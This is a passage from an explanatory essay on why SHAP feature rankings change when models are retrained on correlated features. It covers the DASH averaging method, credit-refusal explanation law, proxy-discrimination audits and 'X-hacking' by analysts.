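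A reversed model can exist even if training rarely produces one. If a share $q = \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$ of models reverse the usual order, where $\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, as in the earlier formula, the flip rate is $2q(1-q)$. It is 43% when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, 27% when it is 1, 4% when it is 2 and 0.3% when it is 3. The premise that a reversed model exists holds in all four cases, but few users would care about a flip rate of 0.3%.

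Caraker and colleagues reply that the flip rate approaches one half as the gap shrinks, so near-symmetry is enough to make a ranking unstable. In the breast cancer data, the pair with the 48% flip rate, worst perimeter and worst area, had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901. They also cite the LendingClub loans, where correlated features kept their order, as evidence that the theorem's conditions do not hold for all correlated features. The reply is fair, but it conflicts with their remark that the impossibility is inescapable for any standard pipeline with correlated features.

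### Is "stable" too strict?

A stable ranking must be the same for all models, so the theorem applies even if only one model in a thousand ranks the features differently. Most users could accept a fixed ranking that matched nearly all models. Caraker and colleagues consider this weaker requirement and ask what share of models a fixed order of two features can match. For interchangeable features, the share is at most one half.

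For other pairs, the relaxation helps a lot. When $\Delta/\sigma$ is 2, the usual order agrees with 98% of models. A user who tolerates a 5% error for each pair can have a fixed, complete ranking if $\Delta/\sigma$ is at least 1.64 for every pair.

Even when two features are equally likely to rank in either order, the rest of the ranking may be unaffected. If two neighbouring features in a ranking of ten swap places and the others stay where they are, the rank correlation between the two models is still 0.99. Such a swap hardly matters to an analyst who wants a rough picture of the model.

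Caraker and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for a group of $m$ interchangeable features, a fixed ranking has an average rank correlation of $-1/(m-1)$ with the models' rankings. The correct average is zero. For two features, their formula gives −1, which would mean that the fixed ranking is always wrong, but it is right half the time.

The theorem does not apply to a single deployed model. A lender who trains once with a fixed seed gets one reproducible ranking, and the conflict between faithfulness and stability arises only when someone retrains the model or compares it with another.

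### Conditional SHAP

The theorem also covers conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. The symmetry argument still holds because swapping two such features also swaps their conditional attributions.

Caraker and colleagues add that conditional SHAP can resolve the order when the effects differ enough. A linear model with two features shows what to expect. If the fitted coefficients are $b_1$ and $b_2$ and the features are normal with variance 1, the variances of the two conditional attributions differ by

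$$(1-\rho^2)(b_1^2 - b_2^2).$$

The feature with the larger coefficient therefore ranks first under both versions of SHAP. If retraining reverses one ranking, it also reverses the other, so their flip rates are equal and switching to conditional SHAP does not improve stability. A larger difference between the true effects makes both rankings more stable.

### Three ways out

Dropping one of the two features would remove the conflict, but Caraker and colleagues point out that it would also change the model's predictions. A lender who keeps the model has to give up one of the three properties.

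Giving up stability means using SHAP in the ordinary way. The ranking describes the deployed model and orders every pair of features, but retraining may reverse some pairs. This is the natural choice for someone debugging that particular model.

A lender can instead give up faithfulness to each model and publish one fixed order of features. Stability alone is easy to achieve. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that a constant explanation would satisfy many stability conditions but be uninformative. Alphabetical order is stable and complete, and for two interchangeable features it agrees with as many models as any other fixed order. When one feature is more important on average, ranking by average importance does better.

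Caraker and colleagues prefer to allow ties. Their averaging method, DASH, is meant to give interchangeable features the same importance, so that a refusal letter can name income and the debt ratio as joint reasons. If five features tie, the explanation omits which of their 120 possible orders the deployed model has. They argue that little is lost, since retraining would change that order. But the order may be what matters to someone who needs to know what the deployed model does, and for such cases they recommend reporting the model's own SHAP values with a warning. A partial order generalizes this approach: it ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked.

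Caraker and colleagues count only single-model rankings and averages with ties as families of methods. They argue that giving up faithfulness leads to ties because interchangeable features have equal average importance. But alphabetical order belongs to neither family, and they dismiss such rankings in their proof as suboptimal, not impossible. Averages over a finite number of models are also almost never exactly equal, so averaging still produces a complete ranking unless the lender adds a rule for which differences count as ties.

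## When does an explanation have to hold for more than one model?

A lender who trains one model and never compares it with another does not have to choose between faithfulness and stability. Whether the lender should compare models depends on the purpose of the explanation. Pliatsika argues in *We need to explain our explanations* that an explanation is underspecified until someone states its context of use, such as an audit or an individual decision. Pliatsika discusses the different SHAP explanations that a single model can receive, but the argument also applies to retraining. To explain a refusal, a lender has to describe the model used to make that decision. A researcher who wants to know what makes borrowers default has to rule out that a finding results from one model's arbitrary reliance on one correlated feature over another. An auditor also needs to compare models, because the verdict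 on a lender should not depend on the random seed used in training.

### Explaining a decision already made

Suppose a lender's deployed model refused an applicant mainly because of the debt ratio, and another model trained on the same data would have refused the same applicant mainly because of income. The second model played no part in the decision, so a letter from the lender giving the debt ratio as the main reason is still accurate.

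US law also focuses on the system that made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). A lender with a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear. These requirements count against using conditional SHAP for refusal letters, since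 it can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use.

The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons and describes two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If a model is a sum of one term per feature, as a traditional scorecard is, the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the marginal SHAP values. Boosted trees and neural networks have no separate score for each factor, so using SHAP for them extends the method in a way the commentary does not discuss.

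The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. In the earlier example, the deployed model's risk score was $-0.2 + 0.04 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.02 \times \text{income}$, and the refused applicant had a debt ratio of 45 and an income of 35. Compared with the averages for all applicants, 30 and 50, the debt ratio adds 0.6 to the risk score and income adds 0.3. Suppose applicants who barely pass have an average debt ratio of 41 and an average income of 47, which gives a risk score of 0.5, the limit. Compared with these averages, the debt ratio adds 0.16 and income adds 0.24, so income becomes the main reason. If the rules accept either reason for one refusal by one model, it would be odd to interpret them as requiring the reason to stay the same after retraining.

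Caraker and colleagues nevertheless regard a change of reason as a compliance risk. They recommend averaging attributions over 25 models and naming income and the debt ratio jointly as the main factors, which they call stable, honest and compliant. But if the lender deploys only one of those models, and that model barely uses income, a letter naming both factors does not accurately describe what the model scored. The letter would be accurate if the lender also made its decisions with the average of the 25 models.

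The number of letters that would change is also smaller than the number of applicants whose top reason changes. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it says that more than four are unlikely to help, and it does not require them to be in order of importance. If income and the debt ratio swap places at the top of the list, a letter that names both still gives the same reasons. In one of Caraker and colleagues' simulations, 20% of reasons changed across models at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. They attribute the dip to a larger gap in importance at moderate correlations, but they don't explain why the gap would be smaller at 0.3.

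The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which marginal SHAP identified more effective changes than conditional SHAP, also supports describing the deployed model. However, the result was largely predictable because their model was a logistic regression. Moving a feature to its mean in such a model lowers the log odds of default by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the feature's marginal attribution, so changing the features with the largest attributions first lowers the log odds as fast as possible. The experiment still shows that the difference between the two methods is large on real loan data, but not that applicants could act on the advice, because they can't change some of the features, such as age.

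### Legal duties in late 2026

US lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB has changed related rules and guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that were withdrawn on 12 May 2025, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and the other about the use of sample forms. Withdrawing a circular does not repeal the regulation it interprets. In April 2026, the CFPB (2026) issued a rule amending Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these amendments concerns the reasons in a refusal letter. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development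 Corporations challenged it in federal court on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Some states add their own duties. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of the data used is less likely to change when a model is retrained than a ranking of reasons, because two models trained on the same data can use the same information about an applicant but weight it differently.

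The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a customer must receive a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The words "actually applied" again refer to the system that made the decision.

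Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations using them about foreseeable circumstances in which a system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Caraker and colleagues argue that the instability of SHAP audits is such a circumstance. This is their own inference, as the wording they quote does not mention SHAP, random seeds or retraining. Even if they are right, a provider would only have to include a warning in the documentation, and would not have to produce the same explanation after every training run.

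### Is model locality harmless?

If an explanation only has to describe one model, it may not matter that explanations of other models trained on the same data disagree with it. Sheh (2026) argues for this view in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators. For Sheh, an explanation that reflects the model but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of a possibly bad model. When a model confuses two highly correlated features, a good explanation can show that it uses the "wrong" one. An explanation that stayed the same across models trained on the same data could hide this from the people who need to correct the model.

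But the lender may have chosen its model arbitrarily. The two lending models from earlier both gave the applicant a score of 0.9, and the lender may have deployed one rather than the other only because of the random seed it used in training. The letter is true, but with a different seed, the applicant would have received a different letter that was also true.

This is more serious if the decision would also have been different. If every sibling refuses the applicant, only the stated reason depends on the seed. If some siblings would have approved the loan, the decision itself is arbitrary, and no explanation method can fix that. The stated reason also matters to an applicant who plans to act on it and apply again. Lowering the debt ratio to the mean would cut the score to 0.3 under the deployed model, which is enough for approval, but only to 0.6 under the retrained one.

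Human decisions can be arbitrary in the same way. Two loan officers may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and the commentary to Regulation B requires the reasons to come from the factors reviewed by the person who decided. That officer's reasons don't become false because a colleague might have given others. Sheh's argument therefore holds on the narrow question of what produced a decision. The reply succeeds against a lender who also offers the explanation as a justification, for example by claiming that the data show this applicant's debt ratio to be the problem. That claim is about more than the deployed model, so the lender would have to check it on other models that fit the data equally well.

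### Learning about the world

Sheh's defence explicitly excludes explanations of reality, but researchers often use SHAP for that purpose. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

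To test how reliable such conclusions are, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, because the true relationship is known only in simulated data. They varied the number of features, the strength of correlation, and the numbers of squared and interaction terms, at three levels each. For each data set, they took the ten best models, whose test accuracies were within 3% of one another, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

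On average, the difference between a feature's highest and lowest rank was about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a list of 20. Some features moved much further, and in one data set with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Wang and colleagues searched over several algorithms, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, so these differences may be larger than those between siblings. But the wider range is the relevant one for a researcher who could reasonably have used any of the algorithms.

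Wang and colleagues also compared the best model's ranking with the ranking that SHAP gives for the true function. The two agreed well on average, but their rank correlation fell to about 0.5 on the worst data sets. Higher accuracy improved agreement but did not guarantee a correct explanation, and correlation between features reduced agreement the most.

With real data, researchers can't check an explanation against the truth, but they can compare several good models with one another. Across the 81 data sets, SHAP tended to recover the true ranking better when the models' SHAP rankings agreed more (correlation 0.79). Agreement between the models' predictions was barely correlated with how well SHAP recovered the ranking (0.09), which fits the earlier finding that models can make similar predictions and still receive different explanations. Agreement between rankings was correlated much more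 weakly with whether SHAP had the direction of effects right (0.33).

Disagreement among good models is a useful warning, but agreement is less conclusive because all the models may share the same error. On real data, for example, ten models could all rely on a feature that is only a proxy for an unmeasured cause. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

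#### Finding genes that affect a drug response

Chen and colleagues' gene experiment shows how such a search for hypotheses might work. They used gene measurements from real patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response caused by 40 of the genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of those 40 genes from a Lasso model than marginal SHAP did.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. Elastic Net combines Lasso's penalty with the squared penalty of ridge regression, which tends to spread weight across correlated features. In the earlier sample with covariances of 1.92 and 1.88, Lasso with a penalty weight of 1.6 kept only $x_1$, with a coefficient of 0.32. Adding half the sum of the squared coefficients to the penalty gives coefficients of 0.12 and 0.09, so both features stay in the model. On the gene data, marginal SHAP recovered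 more of the 40 genes from an Elastic Net model than from a Lasso model. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

Both approaches suit a biologist drawing up a shortlist of genes to test in the laboratory, where missing a gene that matters may be worse than testing one that does not. Sharing credit cannot show which gene in a correlated group is the cause, because a gene with no effect on the response also gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect. The conditions were also favourable, since both the simulated response and the models were linear. The comparison measured how many causal genes each ranking recovered, not whether a new sample of patients would lead to the same shortlist.

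### Testing for proxy discrimination

A model can discriminate without using a protected characteristic such as race if it relies on a proxy for it, such as a zip code. Caraker and colleagues consider an audit that looks for this by comparing the SHAP importance of the proxy, feature $j$, with that of a correlated feature $k$ that is not a proxy, such as income bracket. Let $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$ be the average importances over training runs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between them. Their theorem assumes that the correlation exceeds some threshold and that

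$$|\mu_j - \mu_k| < \frac{z_\alpha\, \sigma}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of models audited and $z_\alpha$ is the critical value of a statistical test, 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. For an audit of a single model, they conclude that the probability of flagging the proxy is one half, apart from a small error term. Two independent audits would then reach opposite conclusions half the time.

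The conclusion does not follow from this condition, because the proof needs the gap to be exactly zero and the condition only requires it to be too small for a test to distinguish from zero. With $M = 1$, it allows a gap of up to $1.96\sigma$. If importances vary normally and the proxy leads by $1.9\sigma$, it ranks first in 97% of models, and two audits disagree only 6% of the time. The result is still approximately right for features with nearly equal importance. At a gap of $0.1\sigma$, the proxy would rank first in 54% of models.

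The probability in the theorem is also over training runs. Two auditors who calculate exact SHAP values for the same deployed model and the same reference cases will always agree. To find out whether this model relies on zip code, they need only this model. The seed becomes a problem when they draw a conclusion about the lender's data or training process, or when they examine a retrained copy instead of the deployed model. In Caraker and colleagues' illustration, two auditors examine models trained with different seeds.

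They add that if a model has unstable proxies for $K$ protected characteristics, a single audit identifies all of them correctly with probability $(1/2)^K$, or 12.5% for three. This calculation treats the verdicts as independent, although they all come from one model. It also assumes that each comparison has a correct answer, but two features that are equally important on average have no correct order.

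A ranking is a poor test for proxy discrimination. If zip code and income bracket have importances of 0.30 and 0.31 in one model and 0.31 and 0.30 in the next, their order changes, but both models rely heavily on zip code. An auditor who measured how much zip code contributes would reach the same verdict on both. But the size of a contribution can also change between models, as in the earlier example, where the marginal attribution of $x_1$ falls from 2 in model A to 0 in model B. An auditor can also compare refusal rates between groups, which depend only on the model's decisions and not on how SHAP divides the credit.

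The legal weight of such a comparison in US lending has changed, however. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a neutral policy. Husch Blackwell notes that lenders are still liable if they use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent. A SHAP ranking is weak evidence of that intent when the seed decides which feature comes first, and how the lender chose the model could be stronger evidence.

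### Choosing a model for its explanation

If retraining can change an explanation, an analyst can retrain until a convenient one appears. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result. Each model has good accuracy and its SHAP values can be correct, but the analyst deceives readers by leaving out the other models.

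Sharma and colleagues tested how easy this is on 23 public data sets. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted its most important feature. They then ran an automated model search for an hour, looking for more accurate models in which that feature was not among the top three. They found none on about a third of the data sets, but on roughly another third, almost every model that was more accurate than the forest met this condition.

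The initial search optimised only accuracy. When they made it also minimise the feature's SHAP importance, it found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 data sets. It took less than six minutes on 14 of these and 55 minutes on the German credit data. They also ran 12-hour searches targeting the four most important features of each data set, and found no acceptable model for 20 of these 92 features.

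These results concern a wide choice of algorithms and settings, and a default random forest is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Sharma and colleagues also estimated SHAP values from small samples, with 50 background rows, so a search for low values would favour models in which the feature's importance happened to be underestimated. In their simulations, they could reverse a feature's apparent effect without losing accuracy only when other features carried the same information, which suggests the same cause as ordinary retraining variation.

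An analyst who changes only the seed has fewer options, but may still find the explanation they want, even when a ranking looks stable. Suppose 98% of siblings rank income above the debt ratio. Two randomly chosen siblings then disagree only 4% of the time, and most users would call the order reliable. Yet a lender who trains 100 siblings has an 87% chance of finding at least one with the opposite order. A low flip rate therefore offers little protection unless the lender picked the model without looking at its explanation.

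Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this. To detect it, they suggest that a reviewer with access to the data train a range of plausible models and see where the reported explanation falls among theirs. A result in the extreme tail would be suspicious but not conclusive, because in the example above, 2% of honest lenders who trained only one model would also report the unusual order. Sharma and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, in enough detail to cover all the models and settings that an automated search could try. For siblings, the plan would also have to fix the seed.

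## Does averaging explanations over many models solve the problem?

If retraining moves credit between income and the debt ratio at random, an average over many retrained models should cancel most of that movement. The simplest method is seed averaging: train $M$ models on the same data with different seeds, compute each model's SHAP values for the same cases, and average them:

$$\bar\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_m, x).$$

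In the earlier example, income leads the debt ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between models, and the debt ratio ranks first in 31% of single models. Averaging over 25 models divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{25}$, reducing it to 0.008, and the debt ratio ranks first in only 0.6% of such averages.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found a flip rate of 18.7% for correlated features in single models and 3.7% in averages over 25 models. Methods that only reduce the sampling noise in one model's SHAP values left the rate at 18.8%, because the variation came from training.

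### The five stages of DASH

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, adds several steps to seed averaging. Caraker and colleagues describe five stages:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10 to 50% of the features, so the models have to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Discard models whose validation score is too far below the best. On real data the tolerance is 5%.
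3. Choose up to 30 of the remaining models that use the features as differently as possible. The selection starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding the one that differs most from its nearest match among those already chosen. In the main simulation, it stopped at about 12.
4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each chosen model and average them.
5. Measure how much each feature's SHAP values vary across the models, relative to the feature's average importance. Caraker and colleagues call this ratio the Feature Stability Index.

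### How stable are the averages?

The main simulation had 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features had the same effect within a group, but effects differed between groups. Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times with new data and defined stability as the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the 50 rankings. On real data, they kept the data split fixed and repeated only the training.

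| Method | Simulation, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer | Superconductors | California housing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 30 models | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| One very large model | 0.938 | – | 0.721 | – |
| Seed averaging | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

In the simulation, seed averaging did as well as DASH without any of its selection steps. Thirty models chosen at random from those that passed the accuracy filter scored 0.976. Averaging therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain, and a lender who only wants a stable ranking can skip DASH's other steps, as Caraker and colleagues advise.

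They also interpret the tie as evidence that independent training removes first-mover bias, the supposed advantage of whichever feature a boosted model uses first. But averaging reduces random variation from any source, so the tie cannot show where the variation came from.

The very large model was meant to answer that question. It had about 15,000 trees, as many as all of DASH's models together, but each tree corrected the errors of the ones before it. It was the least stable method at every level of correlation, but it also predicted worse. Its mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for the best of 30 models. It was already less stable at zero correlation (0.955 against 0.972), where no early tree could favour one correlated feature over another, so correlation does not explain all of its lower stability. In practice, adding trees to one model is still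 not a substitute for training several.

#### What a stability of 0.977 means

The simulation's stability scores say little about the order of features within a group. If a method ranked the ten groups perfectly and ordered the five features in each group at random, the expected correlation between two of its rankings would be

$$1 - \frac{(5^2 - 1)/12}{(50^2 - 1)/12} = 0.990.$$

All the methods scored below this, so features from different groups must also have changed places in the ranking. This happens when a model gives most of a group's credit to one feature, and the group's other features fall below members of a less important group. Averaging spreads the credit within the group, which prevents much of this reordering.

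The benefit is clearer in the top-five overlap, which was 0.92 for seed averaging, 0.86 for DASH, 0.55 for the best of 30 models and 0.43 for the very large model. The five most important features all belonged to one group, so the overlap measures how reliably a method ranks that group first.

Each repetition also used new data, which added variation that averaging over retrained models could not remove. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the data and changed only the training seeds, stability rose to 0.978 for the best of 30 models and 0.995 for DASH. A score above 0.990 means that DASH ordered features fairly consistently even within groups. Because the features in a group had equal true effects, that order must come from chance patterns in the sample.

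#### Where DASH does better

DASH was clearly more stable than seed averaging on the breast cancer data. But choosing at random from its filtered models still gave a stability score of 0.919, so varying the settings mattered much more than selecting models carefully. Changes in settings also contributed to the low score of 0.376 for the best of 30 models, because the winner could have different settings in each run. With 200 candidates, the score fell to 0.339. A lender who fixed the settings and changed only the seed might see much less variation.

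In a simulation with curved effects and interactions, DASH scored 0.887 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.811 for the best of 30 models. At a correlation of 0.5, the three scores were within 0.01. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models scored higher than DASH, at 0.976.

The Feature Stability Index is less useful than it appears. Caraker and colleagues count its rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance in the main simulation as a success, but they also want to detect correlated features by looking for high importance together with a high index. With such a strong negative correlation, hardly any feature can be in the upper half on both, even though every important feature in the simulation was closely correlated with four others at the higher correlation levels. On the breast cancer data, the method did identify several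 of the overlapping measurements of tumour size.

### When to call two features tied

A lender who averages over models still needs a rule for deciding which differences count. Caraker and colleagues propose a Z-test for each pair of features. For features $j$ and $k$, take the difference in importance in each of the $M$ models and compute its mean $\bar\Delta$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The test statistic is

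$$Z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{M}}.$$

The two features count as tied if $Z$ is between −1.96 and 1.96. With a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, 25 models give $Z = 2.5$, so income ranks first, but five models give only $Z = 1.1$, so the features are tied.

Five models are also too few for the 1.96 threshold, which assumes a known standard deviation. When $M = 5$ and the features are equally important, the test wrongly treats them as different about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

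To save computation, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with 5 models and going to 10 and then 25 only for pairs that remain unclear. They estimate that this takes about 12 models per data set on average. They present the scheme as a heuristic because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false result.

A significant result applies to the average over models, and individual models can still disagree with it. In the example with $Z = 2.5$, 31% of single models put the debt ratio first. With enough models, the test finds a significant difference between almost any two features. If the average gap is a tenth of the standard deviation, 400 models give an expected $Z$ of 2, even though 46% of them reverse the order.

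A significant result also doesn't show that one feature matters more in the population, because all the models learn from the same sample. In the earlier sample with covariances of 1.92 and 1.88, the models from most seeds might give $x_1$ more importance. The test would then rank $x_1$ first with high confidence, even though the true effects are equal.

#### The ensemble-size formula

Write $\Delta$ for the true average gap between two features and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation between models. An average over $M$ models reverses the usual order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$. To keep this at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ has to be at least 1.645, and squaring gives

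$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this is $2.71 \times 9 = 24.4$, so 25 models are enough. A gap half as large would require four times as many, and if the gap is zero, no number of models is enough.

The 5% is the chance that one average ranks the two features in the unusual order. Two independent averages would disagree 9.5% of the time, and lowering that rate to 5% would take 35 models in the example. The Z-test is stricter. With 25 models, the expected $Z$ is only 1.67, so the test would separate the features in about 39% of repetitions, and the result would be a tie in the rest. Separating them 80% of the time would take about 71 models.

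Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models, but this gives a rough guide at best. In the example, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.13, larger than the gap itself. Even if $\sigma$ were known exactly, the formula would give only 5 models if the pilot overestimated the gap by one standard error. If the pilot underestimated it by three quarters of a standard error, the estimate would be close to zero, and the formula would give an almost unlimited number.

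For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15 and the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that averages over 25 models still reversed this pair 29.8% of the time, while averages over 50 never did, although the formula predicts 14%. They probably saw no reversals at 50 because they had trained only 50 models for this check, so every average of 50 used the same models.

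They also prove that no unbiased method can have lower variance than the plain average. The proof uses a formula for statistical information that holds for normally distributed attributions but not in general. A single defective model can also distort the average. Dropping the most extreme 5% of attributions at each end would protect against a few defective models and, for normal data, would require less than 1% more models for the same precision.

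### Resampling the data

Seed averaging keeps the training data fixed. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, vary the data as well. They draw bootstrap samples (random samples of the rows with replacement), fit a model to each, and compute SHAP values on the rows left out. For each feature $j$ they add up the absolute SHAP values in each run. The distribution of these totals over the runs then gives the feature's score,

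$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the other totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all of them. A feature scores well if models use it often, rely on it heavily and do so consistently.

Correlated features can do badly on this score even when they matter as a group. Suppose each model uses only one of two near-duplicate features, chosen at random, and the feature it uses has a total of 20. Each near-duplicate then has a total of 20 in half the runs and zero in the rest, so its score is $0.5 \times 20^2/10 = 20$. An independent feature with totals around 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. Yet all three features have the same average total, and the two near-duplicates together contribute twice as much as the independent feature in every run.

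Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated cases with 1,000 features, of which ten carried a signal. Eight of these ten features ranked in the top 12, both with 1,000 bootstrap runs and with only ten. A single SHAP run put four in the top 12 and gave no credit to the feature with the strongest signal. That run was not typical, since the feature received credit in all 1,000 bootstrap runs. Because the signals were related only through the outcome, the simulation tested how well the method finds weak signals among many irrelevant features, but not how it divides credit among near-duplicates.

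The justification for using few runs is a proof that the totals are approximately normal when the SHAP values of different cases are independent. But all the cases in a run share one fitted model, so their SHAP values are not independent. If that model relies on $x_1$ instead of $x_2$, the SHAP values of $x_1$ are larger for nearly every case. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-duplicates, the distribution of the totals across runs can have two peaks, and a mean and standard deviation from ten runs would describe it poorly.

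### Which model does the average describe?

The main objection to all these methods is that the average may not describe any model in use. The same objection applies to the letter naming joint reasons. Caraker and colleagues say that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. If that model gives the debt ratio 0.6 and income 0.3, an average of 0.45 for each is wrong about how it scored the applicant.

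Shapley values are linear in the model, which provides a partial answer. Let $\bar f$ be the model that averages the outputs of $f_1, \dots, f_M$. With the same background data, each coalition value of $\bar f$ is the average of the members' coalition values. The Shapley formula combines coalition values with fixed weights, so

$$\phi_j(\bar f, x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_m, x).$$

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses this property to explain ensembles through their members. The two lending models from earlier have the average

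$$0.6 + 0.03 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.03 \times \text{income}.$$

This model also gives the applicant a score of 0.9, and its own attributions are 0.45 for each feature, so the averages are correct if the lender deploys it.

The equality holds only if the lender averages the same output that SHAP explains. SHAP software for boosted classifiers often explains the log odds, while a lender may average probabilities. If two models give default probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average probability is 0.745, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 0.91. The averaged log-odds attributions explain the 0.91, not the 0.745, and they would not explain a majority vote either.

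Averages of absolute values do not have this property. Suppose feature $u$ has a coefficient of 0.5 in half the models and −0.5 in the other half, while $w$ always has 0.3, and both features are normal with variance 1. The mean absolute SHAP values, averaged over models, are 0.40 for $u$ and 0.24 for $w$. But the averaged model ignores $u$, so its own importances are 0 and 0.24. *The Attribution Impossibility* defines DASH using averages of absolute values, whereas the five-stage version averages the signed values, and only the signed version is guaranteed to describe the averaged model.

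A lender that keeps a single deployed model can still use the average to audit it. Caraker and colleagues recommend recording the deployed model's own SHAP ranking next to the DASH ranking and reporting unstable features as a group. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while the deployed model's own values explain its decisions.

### Deploying and explaining an ensemble

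Using the averaged model for decisions also makes the decisions depend less on the seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) proves this for bagging, which trains each model on a random part of the data and averages the predictions. For predictions between 0 and 1, averaging 320 models is enough, with any learning algorithm, to ensure that two runs with different seeds have at most a 10% chance of differing by 0.1 or more on a given test case.

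In a test on one simulated data set of 100 cases, the predictions of two single neural networks differed by more than 0.1 for 75% of pairs of seeds. The predictions of two bagged models, each with 320 networks, never differed by that much.

The theorem covers predictions and quantities such as treatment effects, not attributions. But by linearity, a bagged model's attribution is also an average over independently trained members. Attributions can range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the same argument requires about 1,240 members in the worst case. Even then, two features with nearly equal attributions could switch ranks.

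Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue more generally for averaging the models first and then explaining the averaged model. Their argument concerns measures that compare prediction errors, such as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which is the increase in error when the analyst refits the model without a feature.

For the earlier models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, LOCO gives different results depending on whether the lender averages the models or their importances. With noise of variance 1, each model has an error of 1.2. The best model without $x_1$ is $1.9x_2$, with an error of 1.19, so $x_1$ has an importance of −0.01 in both models and appears useless. The average of the two models is $x_1 + x_2$, with an error of 1. Leaving out $x_1$ raises this error by 0.19, which is the correct importance. The two models err in opposite directions, so averaging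 them cancels their errors. Averaging the importances doesn't cancel these errors, and the result is still −0.01.

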